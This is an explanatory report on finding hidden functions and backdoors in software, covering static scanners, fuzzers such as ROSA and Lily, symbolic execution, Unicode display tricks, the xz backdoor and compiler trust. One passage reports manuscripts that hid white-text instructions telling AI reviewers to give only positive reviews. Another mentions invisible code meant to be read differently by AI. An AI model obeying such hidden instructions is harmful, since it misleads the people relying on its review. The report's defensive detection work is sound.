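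The second agent confirmed an exploitable flaw in 83 of the 654 clean files, or 12.7%. Including files with only partial evidence raises the total to 95, or 14.5%. The most common CWE category among the confirmed flaws, with 27 cases, was flaws that let an attacker exhaust the computer's memory or processing time. Predictable random numbers accounted for 29 cases, split across two CWE categories. Nine cases involved password protection that is too quick to crack, and seven involved access to files outside the intended folder.

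Some of these flaws, including the weak password protection, were of a kind that the scanners didn't report anywhere in the collection. Others were of a kind that Bandit reported in other files but missed in these. New rules could help with the first problem, but the second may require better analysis of what the surrounding code does.

The percentages are weak evidence about everyday code, because 106 of the 120 confirmed flaws came from one collection of deliberately risky programs. In the only manually curated collection, the second agent confirmed just 2 of 37 suspected flaws. No human expert checked the verdicts, and a model that wrongly flags a flaw may also wrongly confirm it. For random numbers, confirmation often showed little more than that the generator was not designed for security. The second agent also tested only what the first had flagged, so files counted as clean may still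 contain flaws.

The study concerns vulnerabilities. The agents compared the code with CWE's catalogue of weaknesses, not with a description of what each program was for, so the study's figures can't be used to estimate how many hidden functions would pass a scan. The figures do show that even for the problems these two scanners were designed to find, a clean result is weak evidence that the code has none.

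In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit when they used scanner results to improve code. A model wrote programs and revised them over five rounds, and hidden tests then checked whether the programs worked and were secure. The share that passed rose by 6.7 percentage points with feedback from the static analyser CodeQL, and by 25.2 points with feedback from attacks that the researchers' system ran against the programs.

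### Missed functions and false alarms

A static tool can usually catch more hidden functions only by raising more false alarms. A rule that flags every comparison between user input and a fixed string finds the sudo backdoor, but it also flags many harmless option names. A rule limited to password routines flags far less but misses a secret command elsewhere in the program. Better analysis can catch more hidden functions while raising fewer false alarms, though no analyser can judge every program correctly.

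An older Android tool, HsoMiner, shows the cost of a broad search. It flagged 18.7% of more than 300,000 apps, far too many for people to inspect. Difuzer's 3.5% is much more manageable but still high for an app store. Suppose that one app in 1,000 contains a logic bomb and that Difuzer finds every one of them. The precision formula then gives

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.0354 × 0.999) ≈ 0.028,

so about one alarm in 36 would be correct. The rate of one in 1,000 is invented, and perfect recall is generous to Difuzer.

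The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how much code is under review. Someone about to install a single AI-written program can check 20 false alarms in an afternoon. An app store would need a much stricter rule or a large staff. For a single important program, it therefore makes sense to use the broad rule and accept the extra reading.

### Code that no test reaches

One clear advantage of static analysis over testing is that it can examine code that never runs during a test. For example, the line that overrides sudo's password check is in the control-flow graph even if nobody types `let_me_in`.

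One app that Difuzer flagged compared the phone's model name with the word "Emulator" and shut down if they matched. Security analysts often run suspicious apps in an emulator, a simulated phone, where this one would have closed. On a real phone, it continued to its malicious activity. The app stored the word in encrypted form, so a search for suspicious strings would have missed it too. Difuzer found the condition because it traced the model name from the phone's system information to the `if` statement.

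This advantage applies only to code that the analyser has and can follow. Difuzer depends on another tool, FlowDroid, to track data, and FlowDroid cannot fully follow code that an app loads while running or parts that a developer has compiled to machine code. Difuzer treats such code behind a condition as a warning sign, but this does not tell the reviewer what the code will do.

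## What does running the program find?

To find a hidden function by running a program, a tester needs an input that triggers it and an oracle that recognises the result as wrong. Recognising the result can be as hard as finding the input, because after `let_me_in` sudo runs the requested command just as it does after a correct password. But a test that reaches hidden code shows what the code does, while a static tool lists odd comparisons and the reviewer has to work out what they do.

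### Reaching the hidden code

Coverage-guided fuzzing searches for such inputs. AFL++, a popular open-source fuzzer, starts with a few sample inputs, such as an ordinary web request, and makes small random changes to them. During each run, it records which edges of the control-flow graph the program passes through. If a changed input reaches an edge that no earlier input reached, AFL++ keeps it as a starting point for further changes; otherwise, it discards the input. Over many rounds, AFL++ collects inputs that reach code far from what the original samples ran.

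Fuzzers used to get stuck when a program checked its input against a fixed value. Suppose a program runs a block of code only if eight bytes of the input equal a particular value. Those bytes have 256⁸ = 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, possible values. A guess with seven correct bytes fails just like a guess with none, so the fuzzer discards it. At a million guesses a second, trying every value would take more than half a million years.

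A programmer using the name laf-intel announced a fix in *Circumventing Fuzzing Roadblocks with Compiler Transformations* (2016). The compiler rewrites the comparison as a series of nested ones, each of which checks a single byte:

```c
if (input[0] == 0x4c)
  if (input[1] == 0x9a)
    if (input[2] == 0x07)   /* and so on, up to input[7] */
```

Each correct byte now reaches a new edge, so the fuzzer keeps the input that contains it. Each byte takes at most 256 guesses, so all eight take at most 8 × 256 = 2,048. For *k* bytes, the maximum falls from 256ᵏ guesses to 256 × *k*. The real number of runs is higher because the fuzzer also changes parts of the input unrelated to the comparison, but the search is still feasible.

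According to AFL's *laf-intel instrumentation*, the rewriting covers comparisons of up to 64 bits by default, enough for the eight bytes in this example. AFL++'s *README.laf-intel.md* lists a similar option for functions that compare text, including the `strcmp` in the sudo backdoor. With that option, the fuzzer needs at most 2,304 guesses to find the nine-character password.

*REDQUEEN* (Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues, 2019) describes a different method for the same goal. Its fuzzer observes which two values the program compares, finds the one that came from the input and replaces it with the other. AFL++ now includes both techniques. Neither helps much if cryptography protects the trigger, or at all if the trigger is something the fuzzer doesn't control, such as the date.

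### Deciding that a behaviour is wrong

A fuzzer that only checks for crashes would reach the sudo backdoor but not report it, because the backdoor doesn't crash the program. Finding a better rule for recognizing wrong behavior is known as the oracle problem. It is hard because machine-generated inputs don't come with correct outputs to compare against.

One solution is a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the results for two related inputs should compare. For example, a sorting program should produce the same list if it gets a million names in reverse order, and a tester can check this without knowing the correct order. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes metamorphic relations as partial specifications, since each one states part of what a correct program must do. They allow a fuzzer to find wrong results as well as crashes. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle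 Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of errors in a checksum function of the C-Blosc2 library.

ROSA, the tool that Kokkonis and colleagues built on AFL++, uses a very general relation of this kind, namely that similar inputs should have similar effects on the computer. It judges these effects by the program's system calls, which are requests to the operating system, and looks for an input that causes different types of system call than the most similar inputs do. It needs no documentation, because it compares the program's behaviour on each input with how the same program usually behaves.

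### How ROSA compares inputs

ROSA first fuzzes the program for one minute and keeps every input that covers a new combination of edges. It treats these inputs as representative of the program's ordinary behaviour. It then fuzzes for as long as the tester has time, which was eight hours in the trials. For each new input, it finds the representative input that ran the most similar code and compares the system calls the program made on each.

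It measures similarity by Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two rows of ones and zeros differ. In an example from Kokkonis and colleagues, the program has four edges and three available types of system call:

```
              edges 1 2 3 4      read  kill  open
new input           1 1 1 1        1     0     1
input A             1 0 1 0        0     0     1
input B             0 1 0 0        (not needed)
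```

The new input differs from A on two edges and from B on three, so ROSA pairs it with A. Their system calls differ in one position, because the program read something when given the new input but not when given A. ROSA treats any difference as suspicious, so it reports the new input. If A and B had been equally close, ROSA would have reported the new input only if its system calls differed from those of both.

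If the first phase is too short, ROSA hasn't yet seen some ordinary kinds of input and later reports them as suspicious. If it is too long, the fuzzer may trigger the backdoor and record its effect as normal. Kokkonis and colleagues tried lengths from 30 seconds to 20 minutes, and even in the worst case 72% of runs succeeded. With the one-minute phase they chose, the fuzzer triggered the backdoor too early in 10 of 180 runs. This never prevented detection, because other kinds of input could still trigger the backdoor, and ROSA had not recorded its effect as normal for all of them.

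A person then has to check the reports. ROSA leaves out repeats, and the reviewer reruns each remaining input under a program that logs the differing system calls. For a real backdoor in the file server ProFTPD, the log showed the server starting a new process, switching it to the administrator's account and opening a command shell. The 14-line input that caused this contained a strange HELP command. The reviewer could easily tell this was a backdoor, because a file server doesn't need to open an administrator's shell for a stranger.

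The sudo report is slightly harder to interpret, because sudo is meant to run commands. BINSEC's *ICSE'25*, a web page by the research team, explains that the fuzzer never had the real password, so if sudo ran a command anyway, there had to be another way past the password check. A tester who included the real password among the sample inputs might lose this advantage, because a successful login would then look normal.

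### What ROSA found

Kokkonis and colleagues assembled a benchmark of 17 backdoored programs. Seven of the backdoors are authentic, four from router firmware and three from attacks on open-source projects. The other ten are synthetic. One is the sudo example, and a researcher who had not worked on ROSA planted the remaining nine in programs that fuzzing researchers commonly test on. ROSA's developers did not know how those nine worked when they ran the tool.

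ROSA had ten eight-hour runs on each of 17 programs and found the backdoor in 149 of the 170 runs, or 88%. It never found the one in a Belkin router with the standard sample inputs for web servers, so the researchers did ten more runs with samples that concentrated on web addresses. These runs raised the number of backdoors found from 16 to all 17, though the overall success rate fell slightly, to 156 of 180 runs, or 87%. Hindsight may have helped the researchers choose the new Belkin samples, because the blind conditions applied only to the planted backdoors.

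In all 24 failed runs, the fuzzer had not produced an input that triggered the backdoor. Whenever it did produce one, the oracle recognised it. Thirteen of the failures came from the Belkin program, and the other 11 came from five programs whose backdoors ROSA found in other runs. A second attempt would probably help with those five. For the image library libpng, where two runs in ten failed, two independent runs would both fail about 4% of the time. But all ten Belkin runs with the standard samples failed, which suggests that better samples would help more than repeated runs.

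ROSA took an hour and a half on average to find a backdoor, not counting the unsuccessful standard Belkin runs. Times ranged from a minute and a half for a Linksys router to five hours for the sound library libsndfile. A reviewer also had to check about seven reports per program, at roughly two minutes each. That figure estimates how many randomly chosen reports a reviewer must check for a 95% chance of finding the backdoor. For failed runs, it counts all the reports a reviewer would have to check before concluding that nothing was there. For the worst program, the reviewer had to check up to 31. The trial included no clean programs, so it gives no false alarm rate, but the failed runs also produced reports, so a reviewer of a clean program would probably have to dismiss a few.

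Stringer, the static tool, detected only 4 of the 17 backdoors and left an average of 308 strings to inspect, about 44 times as many items as ROSA. Kokkonis and colleagues describe this as 44 times more false positives. Stringer was also about 1,900 times faster, so it may be worth running first. But it missed the sudo backdoor, which ROSA found in all ten runs, taking about eight minutes on average and producing a single report to check.

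The researchers left the xz backdoor out of the benchmark because a cryptographic check protects its trigger and no fuzzer could pass it in reasonable time. This exclusion favours fuzzing, because the result of 17 out of 17 covers only backdoors that a fuzzer had some chance of reaching.

ROSA would also miss some hidden functions even after running them. An undisclosed telnet server that starts with the device runs for every input, so ROSA would treat it as normal. A voting program that gives one candidate's votes to another would probably make the same types of system call as one that counts correctly, and differ only in the numbers it writes. ROSA finds rare behaviour with an unusual outside effect, which describes most backdoors but not all hidden functionality.

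### Comparing two versions

Differential testing runs the same inputs through two versions of a program and looks for differences. It suits projects that change constantly. ROSA is too slow to check every change to a busy project, and developers would soon tire of reviewing seven reports each time. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents Lily, a successor to ROSA by three of the same researchers. Lily spends ten minutes on each change.

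Lily keeps the inputs that the fuzzer collected while checking earlier versions. It first runs them on the new version to establish which combinations of system calls are normal there. The fuzzer then explores the new version, and Lily checks each input that reaches new code. If an input produces a combination that isn't among the normal ones, Lily runs the same input on the old version. If the old version doesn't produce that combination, Lily raises an alarm.

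The behaviour must therefore be both new and unusual. Kokkonis and colleagues measured how much each condition contributes by testing Lily on harmless changes to 13 open-source projects:

| Condition for an alarm | False alarms, single changes | False alarms, whole releases |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour is new | 10% of runs | 58% of runs |
| Behaviour is unusual | 14% of runs | 20% of runs |
| Both | 0.2% of runs | 4.3% of runs |

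The 58% shows why comparing versions alone isn't enough. Releases are meant to add and change behaviour, so most of the differences are legitimate. With both conditions, false alarms became rare, and 40 of the 43 that remained for releases came from two libsndfile updates.

Lily detected planted and historical backdoors in 90% of its runs on single changes and 83% of its runs on releases, and it caught every backdoor at least once in 20 attempts. If one change in 10,000 contained a backdoor, then by the precision formula, about one alarm in 23 would be correct. Most projects could check 23 alarms, especially as the reports are short. Each report includes only the changed lines that ran on the suspicious input and led to the unusual system calls. The update to the file server vsFTPd changed 1,407 lines in five files, and Lily's report pointed to seven of those lines. For updates to PHP that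 changed more than two million lines, the reports averaged 11 lines or fewer.

The weak results came mostly from old releases of three projects, where Lily succeeded in only about four runs in ten. These releases had poor fuzzing harnesses, the small programs that pass a fuzzer's inputs to the code under test. The researchers also judged that an attacker trying to get around Lily would need considerable effort and would risk exposure, with no guarantee of success.

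Lily can only find a backdoor that a change introduces. If the old version already contains the backdoor, both versions behave alike. Kokkonis and colleagues suggest checking a project once with ROSA and using Lily afterwards. Lily doesn't help much with a program that an AI system has just written from scratch, because there is no earlier version to compare it with. ROSA can still test such a program.

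Differential testing is much better suited to a translation, such as the port of Bun from Zig to Rust. A translation should add no behaviour, so any difference needs an explanation, even if many will turn out to be bugs or side effects of the new language. A faithful translation would preserve any backdoor in the original, so comparing the two versions would not reveal it.

### Solving for the trigger

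Some triggers depend on conditions outside the input that a fuzzer changes, such as the date and time. *Automatically Identifying Trigger-based Behavior in Malware* (Brumley, Hartwig and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a program that attacks a website only when the computer's clock shows 10:06 on 9 November. A test run at a random minute of an ordinary year has a one in 525,600 chance of triggering the attack.

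Symbolic execution, which Firmalice uses to find ways past a login, can work out the right moment. Brumley and colleagues built a tool called MineSweeper that replaces the clock's answer with unknowns for the month, day, hour and minute. The program then runs normally until it reaches a condition that depends on an unknown. If *F* is the set of conditions so far and *c* is the new one, MineSweeper writes down a formula for each way the program could go:

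*F* and *c*, or *F* and not *c*.

A solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, checks whether each path is possible. MineSweeper then follows the possible paths to the next condition. After four comparisons, the formula for the attack is

day = 9 and hour = 10 and month = 11 and minute = 6.

The solver returns these values, and MineSweeper runs the program again with a false clock so the analyst can watch the attack in a controlled environment. It symbolically executes only the instructions that depend on the clock and runs the rest normally, which saves much work. In the experiments, at most about 5 in 100,000 instructions needed symbolic execution.

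Brumley and colleagues tested MineSweeper on four real malware programs. In nine minutes, it found that the NetSky worm attacked on 26 February 2004 between six and nine in the morning. It found two attack dates and a stop date in the MyDoom worm in 28 minutes, the window title that activated a keylogger in two minutes, and the network commands that an attack tool responded to in 21 minutes. The researchers could check these results against what analysts already knew, but a test on four pieces of known malware does not provide a recall or false alarm rate. They also had to write a shortcut for a standard text-search function before the keylogger analysis ran at a reasonable speed.

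The number of paths is the main difficulty. A program with *n* independent two-way conditions has 2ⁿ paths, so 30 such conditions give more than a billion, and loops add more. The solver may also run out of time or memory on a single hard formula, in which case MineSweeper abandons that path and tries another. A search that finds nothing may therefore have left much of the program unexplored.

The user must also choose which input sources to treat as unknown. MineSweeper suggests candidates based on what the program reads, but a user who picks only the clock won't find a trigger that depends on the computer's name.

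*On Benchmarking the Capability of Symbolic Execution Tools with Logic Bombs* (2017) tested three tools on programs with such triggers. Angr did best, solving 21 cases, about a third of the total, while KLEE solved nine and Triton three. Triton could not handle even `atoi`, a standard function that turns text into a number. Current versions of the tools may do better, but the survey *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) still lists triggers that involve several stages or check for particular files or running programs as an open research question.

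### Watching the program in a sandbox

A simpler method is to run the program in a sandbox, an isolated real or simulated computer, and record what it does, such as which files it opens, which other programs it starts and which computers it contacts. *Identifying Dormant Functionality in Malware Programs* (Milani Comparetti, Salvaneschi and colleagues) describes this as the usual way to analyse suspected malware automatically.

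Comparing the record of a run with the program's description works best for hidden functions that are always active, which ROSA tends to overlook. The undisclosed telnet server would open a network port as soon as the device started. The payment function that emails card numbers to its developer would contact a mail server during the first test payment, and the reviewer would only need to ask why a payment program sends email to that server. The reviewer doesn't need a fuzzer or the ability to read the code.

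A conditional function may do nothing during a test. Brumley and colleagues describe an analyst who runs a program, sees nothing, guesses which setting to change and tries again until time or patience runs out. The function may require a date that is months away or a particular company's computer. It may also require a state that a short test never reaches, such as the ten-thousandth login. Fuzzers have the same problem with such counters, because they usually restart the program for each input. Some programs also check for a sandbox, like the Android app in Difuzer's trial that closed on an emulator.

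Milani Comparetti and colleagues therefore looked for functions that a program contains but did not use during the test. Their tool, Reanimator, identifies which code produced a known behaviour in one program and searches for similar code in others. Zanero, one of the researchers, reported in slides that it found many functions that had not appeared in sandbox runs, on collections that included more than 10,000 malicious bots. Because Reanimator needs an earlier example of the behaviour, it is more useful against malware that reuses old code than against a function newly written by a person or an AI system.

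Running unknown code is also risky, as the incident with Mythos 5's package and the security firm's scanner showed. A sandbox for this purpose should contain no real passwords and have no open connection to other systems.

### Reading what no test has run

Tests that fail to trigger a hidden function can still help a reviewer find it. A coverage tool records which parts of a program ran during testing, so the reviewer can inspect the parts that didn't. Suppose sudo's tests include several right and wrong passwords but never `let_me_in`. They will run the normal password check and the added comparison, but not the assignment that declares the login successful. The coverage report will mark that assignment as unexecuted, and anyone who reads the line will see that it overrides the password check.

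The value of such a list depends on its length. If tests ran 90% of a million-line program, reading the remaining 100,000 lines at 200 lines an hour would take 500 hours, though readers could start with the parts that handle passwords, files and network connections. Much of the list will be harmless code for rare errors, and coverage alone can't distinguish it from a hidden function.

Real coverage can be far below 90%. In 337 changes to 12 projects, Kokkonis and colleagues found that the fuzzer reached about 32% of the changed code on average. Some changes were fully covered, while others had very little coverage, mostly because the harnesses were old or had never been written to test that part of the program. With modern harnesses, the fuzzer typically reached nearly all the changed code. Many projects already produce coverage reports to help developers improve their harnesses, and Kokkonis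 and colleagues point out that code the fuzzer repeatedly fails to reach may attract attention for that reason.

The reviewer should look at edges as well as lines, since a line that contains a condition counts as covered even if the condition had the same result every time. Even full coverage of both doesn't mean the tests checked anything. For example, if the payment code also emails the card number, a test that makes a payment and confirms the total will run the emailing code, and the report will list that code as tested.

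## Does the page show everything the machine reads?

A careful reviewer can miss a hidden function because the text on the screen is not the text the machine uses. The compiler may read the characters differently from how they appear, or the file may contain invisible text. The hidden part may also be in a file the reviewer never opened, or in the compiler itself. Reading more carefully doesn't help in any of these cases, but each has a mechanical check.

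### Characters that look alike or don't show

A computer stores text as a sequence of numbers. Unicode is the standard that assigns a number to each character, and it covers more than 140,000 of them. The compiler works with the numbers, while a reader sees the shapes that the screen draws. If *d*(*s*) is what the screen shows for a stored text *s*, the problem is that there are pairs of texts with

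*s*₁ ≠ *s*₂ but *d*(*s*₁) = *d*(*s*₂).

If one of the two is harmless and the other isn't, a reader can't tell which one is in the file.

*Unicode Source Code Handling* (Leroy and Davis, 2024), the Unicode Consortium's guidance for programmers, describes three ways that code can look different from what the compiler reads. First, letters from different alphabets can look the same, like the Latin, Greek and Cyrillic capital A. In one example, a short function appears to set every cell of a table to zero but clears only the diagonal, because one of its two counters is a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin *i*. Second, code that contains Hebrew or Arabic can appear in a different order from the one the compiler reads, because software rearranges text for display when it mixes left-to-right and right-to-left scripts. Third, an editor and a compiler can use different rules for where a line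 ends. A safety check that appears to be on its own line may then be part of the comment above it and never run.

Such a discrepancy can also be an accident. Leroy and Davis point out that a programmer who switches between keyboard layouts can easily type one letter of a name in the wrong alphabet. The program then fails to compile, and the programmer cannot find the cause by looking at the code.

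In *Trojan Source*, Boucher and Anderson built working examples of the direction problem in 12 programming languages. Each program looked as if it would print nothing, but it printed "You are an admin." They expected that most human reviewers wouldn't notice anything odd, such as unusual colouring in the editor, but they didn't test this.

Before publishing in 2021, they warned 19 companies and organisations, nine of which committed to a fix. The recipients disagreed about which tools should check for misused direction characters. The compiler GCC now warns about them by default, and the Rust compiler reports an error. The LLVM project put its check in a separate tool to avoid slowing its compiler, while the Java team considered the problem one for code editors. The code-hosting sites GitHub, Bitbucket and GitLab began displaying the direction characters. GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional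 Unicode text* (2021) advises the reviewer to open a flagged file in an editor that shows hidden characters and check that each one is necessary.

Boucher and Anderson want compilers to ban direction characters, or at least those whose effect the programmer has not ended within the same comment or piece of quoted text. Leroy and Davis oppose a ban because ordinary Hebrew letters can change the order in which code is displayed without any direction characters, and people who write in Hebrew or Arabic need those characters to make their code display correctly. Leroy and Davis instead want editors to keep each element of the code in its place and rearrange text only inside it. That would remove the cause of the problem, but only for reviewers whose editors display code this way, whereas a compiler warning reaches everyone who builds the program.

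False alarms mattered little in practice. At Boucher and Anderson's request, GitHub searched more than a billion commits from 2021 for unclosed direction characters in comments and quoted text. It found 7,444, or fewer than one in 130,000, and 98.8% of them were harmless. The rest used similar tricks, but the cases that Boucher and Anderson describe include a security tool's own demonstration and experiments by people they had warned, and no successful attack on a project's reviewers. The check's precision was therefore close to zero, but it is still worth running because a project that sees one alarm in 130,000 commits spends almost no time on it.

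That search did not cover lookalike letters. *detecting malicious unicode* (2025), from the project behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, reports that a contributor, James Fuller, submitted a clean-up of several scripts in which he had replaced one letter of a web address with a lookalike. No human reviewer or automated check flagged it. GitHub's comparison view marks such a line as changed, but the old and new versions look identical. The project now scans every file and rejects characters outside the basic English set, apart from a short list of exceptions. This was easy for curl because nearly all its files use only those basic characters. A project with comments in Japanese would need a more selective rule.

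Some characters are invisible. In May 2025 GitHub (2025) added a warning for files that contain hidden text, which it says can make code appear one way and be interpreted another, "especially by AI". Tom's Hardware's *Invisible malicious code attacks 151 GitHub repos and VS Code* reports that the security firm Aikido found at least 151 GitHub projects that attackers had compromised this way between 3 and 9 March 2026. The attackers wrote the malicious code in invisible characters, which a small visible decoder turned back into instructions and ran.

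A reviewer could have noticed the decoder, since few programs have a good reason to run what looks like an empty string. But it came with version updates and small edits that matched each project's style. Aikido suspects that the attackers used language models to write these edits, because tailoring 151 of them by hand would have taken too long. The case is weak evidence about how well reviewers catch such code, because the attackers may not have needed anyone's approval. The same group had used stolen login details in earlier attacks. Aikido recommends automated scanning for invisible characters.

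Testing avoids the display problem because it runs the program as the compiler read it. If the function that clears only the diagonal received a table full of ones, it would leave ones everywhere else, and the mistake would be visible in the result.

### Text in documents that only software extracts

A PDF stores text characters together with instructions for drawing them, including their colour, size and position. Software that extracts the text usually keeps the characters and ignores the drawing instructions. An AI model given the extracted text therefore receives a sentence in white type on a white page like any other sentence, although a person viewing the page cannot see it.

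In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei reported finding hidden instructions to AI reviewers, such as to give only a positive review, in 17 research manuscripts on a public preprint site. The authors had used white or extremely small type, so a chatbot given the file would read instructions that a referee looking at the page would not notice. One author defended the instructions as a trap for referees who use AI against the rules. Their presence doesn't show that they changed any review.

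To check a document for concealed text, a reviewer can compare the extracted text with the page as it appears:

1. Extract the text from the file.
2. Turn each page into an image and run character recognition on it.
3. List the passages that appear in only one of the two results.

A human reader would miss any passage that appears only in the extracted text. Some of these passages will be harmless, such as descriptions of pictures for blind readers, and others will be recognition errors. Passages that appear only in the image matter too, because an AI model working from extracted text would miss them. One example is a contract clause pasted in as a picture.

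Character recognition may pick up faint or tiny print that a person would overlook. The passage then appears in both results and isn't flagged, so the reviewer should also list any text below a certain size or contrast. For a single short document, a reasonable substitute is to copy everything into a plain text editor, which drops the colours and sizes and makes white type readable.

### The xz backdoor

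A reviewer can also see every character correctly but read different files from the ones the machine uses. This made the backdoor in xz Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems, so hard to find in 2024. According to *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the attacker made honest contributions to the project for years, then added encoded data to its test files. A build script activated the data, but only in the release archives, the packaged copies of the source that Linux distributions download.

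The public repository contained test files full of unreadable data, which is normal for a compression tool, but no script that used them. The backdoor reached prerelease versions of major Linux distributions.

Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the xz backdoor by chance while investigating why logins over SSH, the standard remote login service, had become about half a second slower. He had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. On the affected systems, the login service indirectly loaded a library from xz, and he traced the delay to that library. No fuzzer could have triggered the backdoor, but it slowed logins even when it wasn't triggered. A backdoor that started faster might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

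A reviewer can compare each release archive with the repository at the same version. The two often differ for good reasons, because developers add generated build scripts to the archive so that users don't need the tools to create them. The reviewer can regenerate those scripts and compare the results, or skip the archive and build from the repository. Building xz from the repository would have left the test data in place but omitted the script that activated it.

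### Reproducible builds

Most people run a binary that somebody else built, so a reviewer who has read every source file still needs to know whether the binary came from those files. A build is reproducible if anyone who uses the same source, tools and instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Ordinary builds often fail this test for trivial reasons. For example, they may record the time, a folder name or the order in which the computer listed the files. Once the developers remove such differences, several people can build the program independently and compare the results. If an attacker has tampered with one person's build machine, that person's file will differ from the others.

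By 2026, the practice was well established in parts of the open-source world. Debian, a large Linux distribution, has reproduced more than nine in ten of its packages in tests. Tor Browser was an early adopter, and the makers of the Go programming language have offered reproducible versions of its compiler since 2023. In 2025, the Fedora distribution set a target of making 99% of its packages reproducible. Many such figures come from building the same package twice under different conditions. They show that outsiders could check the file that users download, but not that anybody has. Outsiders usually can't check closed software this way because they don't have the source code.

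A reproducible build shows that a binary matches its source, but the source may still be harmful. Two people who built xz from the same release archive could have produced identical copies of the backdoored library. For an AI-written program, the check is useful when an agent delivers both the source and a binary, though a reviewer who can build the program might as well use their own binary.

### A compiler that adds code

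Independent builders can also produce the same harmful binary if they all use the same tampered compiler. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, made this argument in a 1984 lecture. David Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), traces the idea to Paul Karger and Roger Schell, who had noted in a security study of the Multics operating system that an intruder could plant a trap door in a compiler.

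When Thompson's compiler recognised the login program, it added a backdoor. When it recognised its own source code, it gave the new compiler the malicious code for making both changes. The attacker could then delete that code from the source, because the existing binary would put it back whenever the compiler was rebuilt. With such a compiler, sudo could accept `let_me_in` even though the phrase appeared nowhere in the source of sudo or of the compiler. Thompson concluded that checking source code, however thoroughly, can't protect people who run code they have no reason to trust.

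Recompiling the compiler from clean source doesn't help, because the tampered binary does the recompiling. Wheeler considers it impractical to compare a compiler's binary with its source by hand, because compilers are large and change quickly. AI agents can now read some binaries, but compiler binaries are very large.

*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), a shorter paper by Wheeler, brings in a second compiler instead. Call the suspect binary A, its published source S and the second compiler T. In the simplest case, A is supposed to be the result of compiling S with A itself, and the reviewer first confirms that A does reproduce itself from S. The test then has three steps:

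```
1. Compile S with T.            Result: X
2. Compile S with X.            Result: Y
3. Compare Y with A, bit for bit.
```

X will normally differ from A, because T and A translate source into different machine code. But if T works correctly, X does what S describes. If A has no hidden functionality, it also does what S describes, so X and A must give the same output for the same input. Compiling S with A gives A, so Y, the result of compiling S with X, must be identical to A.

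If A contains Thompson's malicious code, the comparison in step 3 fails. X came from T, which has no instruction to add that code, so neither X nor Y contains it.

A match therefore shows that S accurately represents A, provided that T can compile S correctly, the compilation gives the same result each time, and the computer and comparison program are trustworthy. T may contain other malicious code as long as it doesn't affect the test. To pass, an attacker would need to have tampered with T in a matching way, and a reviewer can make that harder by repeating the test with a third compiler. A mismatch is less informative, since a recorded date or the wrong version of S would also cause one.

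Wheeler's dissertation gives a formal proof and applies the method to four compilers, including GCC and a small Lisp compiler with planted malicious code. The method works on compilers of practical size, but someone still has to read the source code, and GCC's is millions of lines long.

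## Can a program be checked against its description or specification?

Wheeler's double compilation can show that a compiler matches its source code, but not that the source code does only what users have been told. For that, a reviewer has to compare the program with its description. Call the set of behaviours that the description declares *D* and the set that the program implements *I*. Hidden functionality can only be in the part of *I* that lies outside *D*:

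*H* = *I* \ *D* = { *b* : *b* is in *I* and *b* is not in *D* }.

The access point's telnet server is in *H* until someone adds it to the manual. *D* \ *I* contains features that are described but not implemented, which are a nuisance but not hidden functionality. Some of *H* is harmless because it is undocumented behavior that users expect, such as a program saving its settings.

Someone has to extract the set *D* from ordinary sentences and the set *I* from code, and by Rice's theorem no method can extract *I* perfectly from every program. The two sets also differ in their level of detail. A manual may mention "reports" while the code writes to a file called `output/report.json`, and the reviewer has to decide whether "reports" covers that file.

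### Certified software and phone apps

Russia made checking code against its documentation part of its certification rules in 1999. Гостехкомиссия России's *Защита от несанкционированного доступа к информации* (1999), a guidance document from the State Technical Commission, covers software that protects restricted information. It defines "undeclared capabilities" as functions that the documentation omits or describes wrongly, and whose use could harm the confidentiality, availability or integrity of data. It defines both static and dynamic analysis as ways of making this comparison.

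The commission set four levels of control. For confidential information, testers record checksums of all files, look for unnecessary ones and confirm that the source matches the binary. For secret information, they also list the possible execution routes through the program's functions, then run the program and compare the routes it takes with the list. Only the two strictest levels require testers to draw flowcharts from the code and compare its algorithms with those in the developer's explanatory note. The commission presumably limited this comparison because it takes so much work, but most certified products could then pass without it, even though the definition seems to call for it. The strictest level also requires certified compilers, which helps against Thompson's attack if the certification is sound.

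The commission's successor approved a new edition of the testing method in December 2020 and made it compulsory from April 2021, according to ФСТЭК России's *Об утверждении методики выявления уязвимостей и недекларированных возможностей в программном обеспечении* (2021). Neither document reports how many undeclared capabilities the testing laboratories have found.

Researchers could automate part of the work for phone apps, because every app in a store has a description and Android makes each app request permissions, such as access to the microphone. *WHYPER* (Pandita, Xiao and colleagues, 2013) looks for sentences in the description that explain why an app needs a permission. Searching for keywords doesn't work well. A search for "contact" would match "Contact me at this address", which has nothing to do with the phone's address book, and miss an offer to share a yoga exercise with friends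 by email, which does. WHYPER therefore analyses the grammar of each sentence and compares the result with a model built from Android's developer documentation.

On 581 popular apps and three permissions (address book, calendar and microphone), WHYPER identified the description sentences that indicate why an app needs a permission with 82.8% precision and 81.5% recall. A permission without a matching sentence is a candidate for *H*. But WHYPER doesn't examine the code, and Pandita and colleagues did not try to detect lies. A voice-notes app, for example, has a good reason to request the microphone but could still use it to eavesdrop.

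CHABADA, the tool presented in *Checking App Behavior Against App Descriptions* (Gorla, Tavecchia and colleagues, 2014), sorted 22,521 Android apps into 32 groups by the topics of their descriptions. It then listed the sensitive operations in each app's code and used a statistical model to find apps whose operations were unusual for their group. One of these, a guide to London restaurants, used the phone's location and the internet like other travel apps, but it also read the user's accounts, phone number and device identifier and sent them to an advertising service that the app's description didn't mention.

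The researchers inspected the five most unusual apps in each group. They judged 26% of these 160 apps malicious, 13% dubious and 61% benign. In a separate test, CHABADA flagged 56% of known malicious apps and 16% of presumably benign ones. Gorla (2015), in *Mining Android Apps for Anomalous Behaviors*, later reported that it flagged over 70% of known malicious apps. At the 2014 rates of 56% and 16%, if one app in 100 were malicious, about one in 29 flagged apps would be malicious.

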